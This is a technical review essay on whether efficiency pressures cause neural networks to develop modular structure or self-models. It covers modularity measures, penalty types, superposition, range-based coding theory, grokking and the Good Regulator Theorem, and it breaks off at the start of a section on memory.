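# Whether neural networks develop modular and self-referential structure because it is efficient

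## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and usually puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activity. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a recurrent network, some connections also lead back, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, with no explicit instruction to divide the work among different parts of the network.

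Some trained networks divide their work among specialised parts, and some contain components that predict or monitor the network's own actions or states. One explanation for both is that such structure is the most efficient way to do the task. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) describes neuroscientists' proposal that modular organisation arose as a by-product of evolutionary pressure to reduce the metabolic energy needed to build, maintain and run neurons and their connections. In an interview with Inverse, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar argument for self-reference. He argued that an agent acting in the world is the one thing always present in its own experience, so a network that has to compress that experience can do so efficiently by using a couple of neurons to represent the agent.

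The explanation makes three claims: the structure appears in the network; it is more efficient, in some stated sense, than other structures that do the job equally well; and training finds it because it is more efficient. The third claim is most often missing. Measuring a trained network's efficiency does not establish this claim, since the network could be modular because its designer made it so and also happen to be efficient. Béna (2026), in his doctoral thesis *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, traces much of the confusion in the field to researchers treating efficiency sometimes as a pressure they impose on a network and sometimes as a property they measure in the finished one.

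### Modules in the wiring and modules in the function

A module is a part of a network that does one job and that an experimenter can change or remove with little effect on the network's other jobs. Researchers look for modules in two places, and the results can differ.

Structural modularity is a matter of wiring: dense connections within groups of neurons and few between them. The usual measure, Q, compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share that random wiring would put there. For two equally large, fully connected groups, Béna and Goodman give the formula

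Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

where p is the fraction of the possible connections between the groups that actually exist. Q is 0 when every cross-connection exists and 0.5 when none does.

Functional modularity means that different jobs depend on different parts of a network, regardless of how the network is wired. The standard evidence comes from ablation, disabling or replacing part of a network to see which abilities suffer. Researchers hope to find a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only job A and damage to part B harms only job B.

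Four neurons are enough to show that a network can have either kind of modularity without the other. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must report a at its first output and b at its second. Let neurons 1 and 3 each compute (a + b)/2, and let neurons 2 and 4 each compute (a − b)/2. The first output is half the sum of all four activities, which equals a. The second is half of (neuron 1 − neuron 2 + neuron 3 − neuron 4), which equals b. Every neuron connects to both inputs and both outputs with weights of the same size, so the wiring has no groups. Disabling neuron 1 spoils both jobs, because the outputs become (3a − b)/4 and (3b − a)/4. Subtracting the average activity of the four neurons from each one reduces the first output to zero, while the second still reports b exactly. Instead replacing neurons 1 and 2 by their mean, and likewise 3 and 4, leaves the first output at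 a and reduces the second to zero, which completes a double dissociation. The parts that do the separate jobs are subspaces, sets of directions in the layer's activity, and each one involves all four neurons.

In the opposite case, a network has two jobs, to report the sum a + b and to report whether that sum exceeds ten. Neuron 1 receives a and passes it to neuron 2, which adds b. Neurons 3 and 4 do the same, and no connection joins the two pairs. Both outputs take the average of neurons 2 and 4. The wiring forms two separate groups, but each group contributes to both jobs. With a = 8 and b = 6, removing either pair cuts the reported sum from 14 to 7 and changes the second answer from yes to no. No damage to these four neurons could harm the second job alone, because that answer is wrong only when the sum is wrong.

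Both cases occur in trained networks. Béna and Goodman trained pairs of 25-neuron groups, each of which saw one handwritten digit, and found only weak division of labour even when Q was above 0.4, which by their formula means fewer than about one in nine possible cross-connections existed. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report the reverse pattern in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They found double dissociations between subspaces in recurrent networks where disabling selected neurons had produced none. They argue that "individual neurons are not specialised" and "the computation is not modular" are different claims, and that the field has often inferred the second from the first.

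They also distinguish modularity from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Superposition describes how densely features are stored, and a network that uses it may or may not let an experimenter disable one computation without disrupting another.

Specialisation, another term people use loosely, concerns what a part does, while structural modularity concerns what it connects to. A neuron that responds only to curved edges in an image is specialised even if it sends its output to every neuron in the next layer. Functional modularity implies some specialisation because it requires parts with different jobs, though the specialised part may be a direction in activity rather than a particular neuron. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) keeps the measurements separate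 by calculating one modularity score from the weights of a recurrent network and another from the correlations between its neurons' activities. Correlations are weaker evidence than ablation. Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that you can learn a car's speed by watching its speedometer but very little about what moves the car.

If a network holds two copies of a component, disabling either one may do no visible harm, so ablating one part at a time can miss both. Partly for this kind of reason, several critics cited in Béna's thesis doubt that even a double dissociation from single lesions establishes a part's function.

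### What counts as self-reference

Feedback alone does not count as self-referential structure. In a recurrent network, nearly every neuron receives signals that depend on its own earlier activity, but no part of the network has to represent that fact. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) lists recurrence under one theory of consciousness and monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise under another.

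A body or action model represents the agent's own body or predicts the effects of its own actions. The established examples are in robots, which can infer their own shape from how their sensor readings change as they move, and use the result to recover from damage. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a similar process proposed in theories of movement and speech in animals. In these theories, a predictor receives a copy of the motor command and generates the sensation that the movement should cause, which is then compared with the actual sensation. A large mismatch indicates an error or an event that something else caused. This process models only things outside the network, such as limbs, sounds and the resistance of objects.

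In activation self-prediction, a network has an additional output that must match its own internal activity. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) added this task to ordinary training and report in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* that the networks became simpler and used their parameters more efficiently, since simple activity is easier to predict. Here the self-model leads to efficiency, whereas the efficiency explanation requires efficiency to lead to the self-model. Efficiency also isn't needed to explain why these networks have a self-model, because the researchers added it.

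Internal-state monitoring is the most demanding notion: a component detects something about the network's current internal state and affects what the network does or reports. For language models, which produce text and can therefore talk about themselves, talk alone is poor evidence, because their training text is full of people describing their own minds. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a self-report that would count:

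- Accuracy: the description is true of the state.
- Grounding: a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, may only be repeating what training taught it.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the network. A model that reads back its own odd answers and concludes that something is wrong with it has made an inference from text.
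- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact about its state before or while it reports it. If an experimenter stimulates neurons that favour the word "love" and the model then says that it is thinking about love, the stimulation may simply have chosen the word.

Lindsey tests grounding by inserting a known pattern into a model's activity and checking whether the self-report changes accordingly. He does not demonstrate the last criterion directly and counts that as a limitation. His criteria cover only self-reports, but a network could in principle monitor itself without reporting it.

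Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the next. A robot can have an excellent model of its arm without any component that registers its own neural activity. A network trained on self-prediction may make accurate predictions, but if nothing else in the network uses them, it isn't monitoring itself in the relevant sense. Schmidhuber's compression argument, if it works, shows that an agent would develop a symbol for itself as an object in the world. Showing that it would also develop a detector of its internal states would take a separate argument about what the detector saves.

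### What "cheap" can mean

"Efficient" covers several quantities that training or evolution could reduce: the size of the weights, the number of weights, the number or length of the connections, the amount of neural activity, the examples or steps needed for learning, and the energy or arithmetic used for each answer. The four-neuron network shows that a wiring can be efficient by one of these measures and much less efficient by another. The table compares the mixed wiring described earlier with two wirings that keep a and b on separate neurons. All three output both numbers without error.

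| Wiring | Connections | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Total activity when a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron mixes a and b | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Two neurons for a, two for b | 8 | 4 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| One neuron for a, one for b, two idle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Engineers routinely penalise the sum of squared weights, which is the same for all three wirings. No wiring of these neurons that outputs both numbers can have a sum below 4, so the penalty does not push training towards separating them. Counting connections instead favours separation by a factor of four. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) derives the general result that mixing channels of information adds nothing to the squared-weight penalty. In the paper's experiments, that penalty left networks dense and without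 modules. A penalty on absolute weights made the wiring sparse but also produced no modules. The bottom row of the table suggests why sparse wiring can fail to register as modular, since a single working neuron per job leaves no groups to find. Penalties on activity, or on weights multiplied by activity, did produce modules. The claim that "efficiency causes modularity" therefore can't be tested until one specifies the quantity being minimised.

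Saving one resource can also mean using more of another. Wiring is shortest when neurons connect only to their neighbours, but signals between distant neurons then have to pass through many intermediate steps. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (2010), on the wiring of a small worm, gives short communication paths and low wiring cost as competing reasons why a nervous system might be modular. Brains seem to compromise between such demands. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes wiring length, material, delay and communication efficiency as balanced against one another, with none minimised alone. In artificial networks, a design with many parts that uses only a few of them on each input needs little computation to run but a lot of memory to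 store.

Learning speed conflicts less obviously with the other kinds of efficiency. Qian and colleagues gave networks a task made of D independent functions, each with its own input, and found that the number of training examples needed before modules emerged grew exponentially with D. To learn that an output does not depend on some input, a network needs examples that differ in that input but are otherwise close together, and each added input multiplies the space those examples must cover. The modular solution was efficient to run, but finding it took a very large number of examples. Once a network had modules, it learned related tasks faster, so whether modularity speeds up or slows down learning depends on whether one counts the examples needed to form the modules.

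### Tests of an efficiency explanation

If networks develop this structure because it is efficient, it should not appear when the pressure for efficiency is removed. Testing this requires a comparison network with the same task, size and starting weights but no efficiency penalty. This is hard to arrange in practice because many standard training recipes shrink the weights by default, which acts as a penalty. A null result with one kind of penalty also does not rule out an effect from other kinds.

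If the claim is right, adding pressure for efficiency should produce the structure, and more pressure should produce more of it, at least until the network can no longer perform its task. A good experiment also tests a different penalty as a control, because if any penalty produced modules, the cause would be constraint in general rather than the particular saving. This is why the contrast Qian and colleagues found between penalties on squared weights and on weighted activity is informative.

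For the claim to hold, the modular solution must use fewer resources than a non-modular one at equal performance. Equal performance matters because penalties usually reduce accuracy, and a network that does less can always use fewer resources. Qian and colleagues found that stronger neural noise made their networks both more modular and less accurate. The modular network should therefore be compared with the most efficient non-modular network of the same accuracy, which experimenters seldom look for.

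Self-models also need to be compared with simpler substitutes. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a system that disables parts of itself, observes the consequences and learns to predict the effect of damage it has not yet tried. As the number of paired trials rose from 4 to 56, its prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. Using these predictions to choose repairs worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a policy that relied only on a record of earlier results. The self-model was accurate and useful, but this comparison does not show that a learner under pressure to be efficient would have built it.

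Finally, the learning process has to be able to reach the structure. Gradient descent and evolution both move in small steps, so they may miss the most efficient solution if they would have to pass through worse ones first. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh (2016) found that large modular networks performed slightly better than non-modular ones, but gradual evolution never arrived at them. By "efficiency" Tosh means performance on the task, not low use of resources, so his result is not evidence against explanations based on the resources that connections use. It does show that the existence of a better modular solution is, by itself, little reason to expect a network to become modular.

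### Rival explanations

The closest rival explanation is that modules form to avoid interference. When two computations share neurons, learning one can damage the other, and separating them prevents this even if neurons and connections are unlimited and unpenalised. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a small network, which has fewer neurons and connections and must also share them more. Béna and Goodman found the most specialisation when neurons and connections were scarce, which fits either explanation. A better experiment would keep the network's size and penalties fixed and change only whether it learns the computations together or one after another, which alters the interference.

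Noise makes the boundary blurrier still. Qian and colleagues calculated the extra error that random fluctuations in a layer of neurons add to the next layer:

ΔL = σ² Σ w² |h|^α.

The sum runs over all the connections between the two layers, where w is a connection's weight, h is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, σ is the strength of the noise and α sets how fast the noise grows with activity. With α = 0, the sum is the squared-weight penalty. With α = 1 or 2, it penalizes strong connections from active neurons, and nonlinear networks trained under it became modular. So networks selected for tolerance of noise and networks selected for low weighted activity would face the same mathematical pressure. I don't think an experiment on the finished networks could tell us whether tolerance of noise or low weighted activity explains the modules, because that depends on what the training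 contained.

Task structure matters independently of any pressure for efficiency. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, specialisation did not develop when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one then revealed much about the other. But a separable task is not enough. The networks in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* had to remember two independent signals, and their neurons still mixed the two unless the training objective included a term that reduced the mutual information between groups of neurons.

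A network's architecture can separate groups of neurons before training begins. In Béna and Goodman's networks, giving each group its own input raised specialisation considerably, and efficiency does not explain that increase. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out that boundaries between groups do not by themselves give the groups meaningful roles. Its method makes groups of neurons compete for inputs, and it reports specialisation under the same competitive incentives in densely trained networks too. This kind of competition rewards using few groups per input, so whether it is a form of efficiency or a rival explanation depends on whether activating a group uses resources.

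The remaining possible explanation is chance. Random starting weights can make one group of neurons slightly better at a job, and that group may then receive larger corrections for it and increase its lead. Béna's thesis reviews work on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task alone about as well as the whole network. Researchers can measure how much chance contributes by training repeatedly from different random starting weights. If modules always form but on different neurons each time, chance determines only their location. Efficiency cannot explain the difference if modules form in only some runs while all the runs use the same resources and reach the same accuracy.

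## Mathematical theory of when efficient networks separate or mix functions

Separated and mixed wirings can have equal squared weights, so some other penalty is usually needed for efficiency to separate functions. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) based one on two facts about biological neurons, that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that firing uses energy. They worked out exactly which data make it efficient, given these two facts, for each neuron to have a single function.

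Their network receives several quantities, which they call sources. For an animal, these might be its position and its distance from food. A layer of neurons with activities z encodes the sources s, and a readout must recover them without error:

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0.

Each W is a table of weights, and each b is a set of biases, constants that a neuron adds to its total whatever the input. Among all networks that meet these conditions, Dorrell and colleagues look for the one that minimises

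⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

which is the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. They call the result modular if each neuron's activity depends on at most one source. This is stricter than functional modularity, which also counts separate subspaces.

### Two sources on two neurons

Suppose two sources, x and y, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A separated code gives each source its own neuron, with activities x + 1 and y + 1, where 1 is the smallest bias that keeps the activity from going negative. A mixed code rotates the sources by 45 degrees, so the activities are (x + y)/√2 + b and (x − y)/√2 + b, where b is the bias. Rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the two codes can differ in efficiency only through their activity.

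A neuron's average squared activity is the average square of its signal plus the square of its bias, because the signal averages zero. Rotating the signals doesn't change the total of their squares either, since (x + y)²/2 + (x − y)²/2 = x² + y². The total average squared activity of the two codes can therefore differ only because of their biases.

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the square where x and y each run from −1 to 1. The average of x² is half its integral from −1 to 1, which is 1/3, and the same holds for y², so the two signals contribute 2/3. The separated neurons add two squared biases of 1, for a total of 8/3. The mixed neurons need larger biases because (x + y)/√2 falls to −√2 when x and y are both −1. With b = √2 on each neuron, the squared biases add 4, for a total of 14/3.

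If the data instead fill the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, which leaves out the corners of the square, the density of x is 1 − |x|. The average of x² is then twice the integral of x²(1 − x) from 0 to 1, which is 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6, so the two signals together contribute 1/3. The separated code still needs biases of 1, because x reaches −1 when y is 0, and its total is 7/3. The mixed neurons need biases of only 1/√2, because x + y never falls below −1. The squares of these biases add up to 1, so the mixed code's total is 4/3.

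| Data | Code | Signals | Biases | Expected squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Separated | 2/3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Square | Mixed | 2/3 | 4 | 14/3 |
| Diamond | Separated | 1/3 | 2 | 7/3 |
| Diamond | Mixed | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

A mixed neuron needs a bias large enough for the most extreme combination of its sources. If both sources can be extreme at once, that bias is large and separating the sources is more efficient. If they can't, a smaller bias covers both, and mixing can be more efficient. Suppose each source ranges from −1 to 1, so that together they fill a square, and remove the corners where |x| + |y| > k, with k between 1 and 2. The bias penalty is then k² for mixed neurons and 2 for separated ones, so mixing is more efficient when k is below √2. At k = √2, the cuts remove about 17% of the square and leave a regular octagon.

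These results depend on whether every combination of extreme values of x and y occurs, however rarely, and not on whether x and y are independent. Because x and y are independent on the square but not on the diamond, those two cases can't distinguish the explanations, but data placed only on the four corners of the square can. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each occur 45% of the time, and the other two corners 5% each. The sources now have a correlation of 0.8, yet the separated code still has a lower cost than the mixed code, 4 compared with 6.

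### The general condition

Dorrell and colleagues turn this into a geometric test that works for any number of sources. They shift each source to have an average of zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. They then build a matrix F with each source's squared minimum on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's covariance everywhere else. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The most efficient network is modular if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the region a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose.

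In the square and the diamond, both minima are −1 and the covariance is zero, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square, sticks out of the diamond and just touches the sides of the octagon. Correlation affects the test because covariances tilt and stretch the ellipse, but it can't cause mixing if the data reach every corner. The weight penalty λ does not appear in the condition. The researchers built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the optimal code from separated to mixed.

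The same reasoning extends to recurrent networks that have to produce two rhythms. For example, cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1, so the two signals never reach their minimum together, and that corner of their joint range is missing. Dorrell and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks under their constraints mix two frequencies if one is a whole multiple of the other. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the signals eventually come close to every combination of values, and the networks should separate them. Simulations were consistent with these results.

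The theorem covers linear networks, but its main prediction also held in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a network of rectified (ReLU) units, which output zero when their total input is negative, received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden layer separated them if activity and weights were penalized, but not if the constraints were removed. Removing the extreme combinations of answers caused much more mixing than correlating the answers to a similar degree while keeping those combinations.

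The theory also offers an explanation for two conflicting studies of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. The cells' firing patterns warped towards rewards in one study, where rewards had fixed locations, but stayed purely spatial in the other, which included periods when rewards could appear anywhere. In simulations, the codes for reward and position stayed separate until every room had fixed rewards. This explanation came after the results were known, and the authors say the theory still needs experimental validation.

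The theorem is sharp partly because it assumes perfect reconstruction. Under that assumption, a corner that the data reach once in a million examples matters as much as one they reach constantly. If small errors are allowed, the most efficient network can ignore very rare points, so real networks should respond partly to the range of the data and partly to how often each point occurs.

The result that weights don't affect whether neurons separate or mix sources is also fragile, because real inputs usually combine sources. A pixel's brightness, for example, depends on both the lighting and the object's colour. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) derives the exact condition for separation to be optimal when inputs are linear mixtures of sources. If two sources affect the inputs in similar ways, the squared-weight penalty favours neurons that also represent them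 in similar ways. This can make mixing optimal where separation would otherwise be, or the reverse, depending on how the weight effect lines up with the range effect. The method generally requires more neurons than data points, but the result also holds for smaller networks when the unrestricted optimum needs only a few neurons.

### When there are more features than neurons

The balance between separating and mixing functions shifts when neurons are scarce. In the simplest case, a network has two features and only one number to store them in. Each feature independently has value 1 (present) with probability p and value 0 (absent) otherwise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use the number. A dedicated code stores the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, for an expected squared error of p. A shared code stores the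 first feature minus the second, then reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The features then cancel and the readout misses both, giving a squared error of 2, so the expected squared error is 2p².

Sharing is better whenever p, the probability that a feature is present, is below 1/2. For features present one time in ten, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Better guesses about missing features would change this threshold, but the advantage of sharing for rare features comes from the difference between p and p². Sharing requires a nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout of the shared number leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

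Two such features satisfy the range condition because all four combinations of present and absent occur. A network should separate them if it has spare neurons, is penalised for activity and must make no errors. If it has only one number to represent both features and can make occasional mistakes, sharing is the better solution for the same data.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described the trade-off for larger networks. For a linear network, the loss behaves like

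Σ I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the direction that stores feature i and I_i is the feature's importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, and grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. Adding a ReLU at the output changes this, because it removes negative interference at no cost when only one feature is present.

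Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with five hidden ReLU neurons on ten features of unequal importance. When each feature was present about half the time or more, every neuron served one feature. When each feature was present only 5% to 8% of the time, the best networks represented eight features with the five neurons, and every neuron served several. The network's size and task were the same, so the rarity of the features determined whether neurons specialised.

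A network can store features in fewer dimensions than it needs to compute with them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to compute any ordered list of d logical ANDs, each of which reports whether two given features are both present. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store d answers in a number of dimensions proportional to log d. Under their assumptions about depth and numerical precision, a network that can compute every such list needs a width proportional to at least √(d log d). For a million answers, leaving out constant factors, that is about 14 dimensions for storage and a width of at least 3,700 for computation. Sharing neurons among answers therefore still takes far fewer neurons than using one per answer, but it helps less with computation than with storage.

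Training may not produce shared computation even where it would help. In an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that Shi and colleagues describe, a network with 50 neurons had to apply the same simple nonlinear function to 100 separate features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether a network of a given size separates or shares computation.

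A neuron can mix features even when the network has room to give every feature its own direction. Shi and colleagues also cite work on such networks by Lecomte and colleagues, in which random starting weights sometimes caused several features to share a neuron. Penalties that favour sparse activity could then keep them there.

### Shared pathways learn faster

Efficiency can also mean learning in fewer steps. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied this in networks that are linear except for gates, which open different pathways for different tasks. Their network has M input channels and M output channels, and must learn to send information along any of the M² routes between them, with the same transformation required on every route. The network could give each route its own pathway or send them all through shared hidden connections.

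Let P be the number of routes that pass through a hidden pathway. For each independent pattern in the data, the learning equations are

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂(S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁²(S − B₁²B₂D).

B₁ is the strength of the input and output connections, and B₂ is the strength of the hidden ones. S measures how strongly the input predicts the target, D is the variance of the input, and τ sets the time scale. The bracket shrinks to zero as the network learns the pattern. With ten channels on each side, a private pathway has P = 1 and a fully shared one has P = 100. If both start with the same connection strengths, the shared pathway's hidden connections initially grow 100 times as fast as the private pathway's, and its input and output connections grow ten times as fast. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the private ones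 have learned much.

Saxe and colleagues found that networks reliably came to use shared pathways once training covered about 40% of the routes, and could then handle routes they had never practised. Experiments with transformed images of digits and objects showed a similar threshold. However, when the initial weights were large rather than small, the networks still learned the practised routes but formed no shared representation and failed on new ones. The analysis takes the gates as given, so it doesn't explain how a network would learn where to send each signal.

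Whether this counts against modularity depends on what the pathways share. Because every pathway needs the same transformation, the winning solution is close to a reusable module, with one component doing the same job for many tasks while the gates determine where its output goes. The race between pathways favours reusing a component over duplicating it, but gives no reason to combine unrelated jobs in one component. Reuse can still look like mixing in individual neurons. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the analysis to ReLU networks and reports that the fastest-learning solution reuses neurons across contexts, so single neurons respond to structured combinations of features.

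### Efficiency pressures in ordinary training

Ordinary training meets some of the conditions in these theories. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU neurons keep activity non-negative and that weight decay, the standard practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step, penalizes large weights. But in their original theory the penalty on activity separates the sources, and standard training seldom includes one. This fits the contrast Qian and colleagues found between penalties on weights and penalties on activity.

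Weight decay affects how much a network's features overlap, but in a way that doesn't help the efficiency explanation. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to store 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. With weak weight decay, or a term that kept the features' weights from shrinking, the networks represented nearly all the features in overlapping directions. Strong weight decay reduced the overlap by making the networks drop most of the features, not by giving every feature its own direction, which was impossible with so few dimensions.

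Width is probably scarce in language models too. They must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, which are words and word fragments, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in all of them. They measured the final layer, which turns activity into predictions, so their results are weaker evidence about how the earlier layers divide up computation.

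A bias towards simple functions is harder to connect to modules. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links the smallest weights that can implement a function to the length of the shortest program that computes it. If keeping weights small leads to short programs, it may also lead a network to learn reusable rules instead of long lists of exceptions. But separated and mixed networks can compute the same function, so the function's simplicity alone cannot determine which structure develops. The result also applies only loosely to standard practice, because training for large networks now usually shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. According to the paper, this breaks the classical interpretation of weight decay as a prior belief in small weights.

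### Weight decay and grokking

Grokking is the clearest case of weight decay selecting one mechanism over another. A network groks when it first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later begins to get the new ones right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two circuits, or internal mechanisms, compete inside the network. One forms quickly and memorises the examples, while the other forms slowly and computes the general rule, but needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers.

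The total loss in their account is the prediction error plus (α/2)‖θ‖², where θ is all the weights and α is the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, greater confidence still lowers the prediction error, but larger weights raise the penalty. The network can reduce the total by strengthening the circuit that gives more confidence for the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and weakening the other.

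This account predicts that, below some critical dataset size, memorising needs smaller weights than the general rule to reach the same confidence, because each new example adds to what the memorising circuit must store while the general rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues tested this on modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights for the same confidence, while networks that used the general rule did not.

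The researchers then continued training networks that had already learned the rule, using only a small part of the original data. With few enough examples, memorising became more efficient than using the rule, so the networks went back to memorising and failed on new problems. As the theory predicted, the final accuracy depended on the number of examples but not on the strength of the weight decay.

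This explanation is incomplete, because weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking can occur without it, and suggested that gradient descent itself might have a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) later reported grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay and a steadily rising weight norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from several such results that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. A rising norm doesn't by itself show that the general rule is inefficient, because the network's confidence may be rising too.

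*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers whether smaller weights help a network find the rule or finding the rule allows the weights to shrink. Resetting the weights to their original norm during training still produced fast, consistent generalisation. The paper attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, roughly the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay would then help partly by making each update relatively larger, without favouring the circuit that needs smaller weights.

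When weight decay is used, its strength still strongly affects whether networks grok. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several decay strengths. None grokked at 0.001 or 0.01, all did from 0.1 to 1, three did at 2, and none did at 5. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks in a given setup grokked at almost the same weight norm. At a decay strength of 3, that norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to reach it varied sevenfold. Weakening the decay to 0.3 raised the norm to about 63, so there is no universal norm at which the general rule takes over.

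None of these experiments shows that weight decay separates functions. The general rule can be more efficient than memorisation even when both use the same neurons, and the circuit-efficiency account doesn't require the two mechanisms to be in different parts of the network.

### What the theory licenses

In theory, efficiency favours one source per neuron if activity is penalised and cannot go negative, there are enough neurons, and the data contain sufficiently extreme combinations of the sources. If activity can go negative, as in networks of tanh neurons, the biases in the two-neuron example disappear and both codes incur the same penalty. If there are too few neurons and features are rare, sharing neurons is more efficient. Ordinary weight decay alone therefore gives little reason to expect a separate neuron for each job.

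These results don't explain self-reference either. The range theory treats an agent's own position like any other source. Its condition can determine whether that source gets its own neurons, but only assuming the network must represent it. Selection theorems, which derive internal structure from good performance, address whether the network must represent the agent's position at all.

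## Arguments that good performance requires modular memory and a self-model

An argument from competence holds that an agent cannot do well without certain structure, so any process that selects for success will produce that structure, however many resources it takes. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) uses that term for results about what kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. He wants such theorems to settle whether agents that behave alike must also be built alike. Most existing ones are about what information an agent has, and several still need an assumption about resource use.

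### The Good Regulator Theorem

The oldest of these arguments is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts to keep an outcome steady. The outcome depends on the system's state and the regulator's action. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how spread out they are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

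Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes an action that leads to outcome 2. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. All its actions in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system, and conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

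This definition allows the mapping to be trivial. A latch that holds a door shut in all weather produces an outcome with zero entropy, and it counts as a model of the weather because it responds to every kind of weather with the same action. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator that copies the system's state to its output would also count, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see that state perfectly. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that a definition this permissive provides no evidence that agents need internal models. The definition of "good" is equally permissive. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as good because the temperature hardly varies.

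Conant and Ashby's theorem depends on simplicity as well as performance. They acknowledge that other regulators may succeed just as well without being models, but dismiss them as "unnecessarily complex".

### A memory that must serve many later decisions

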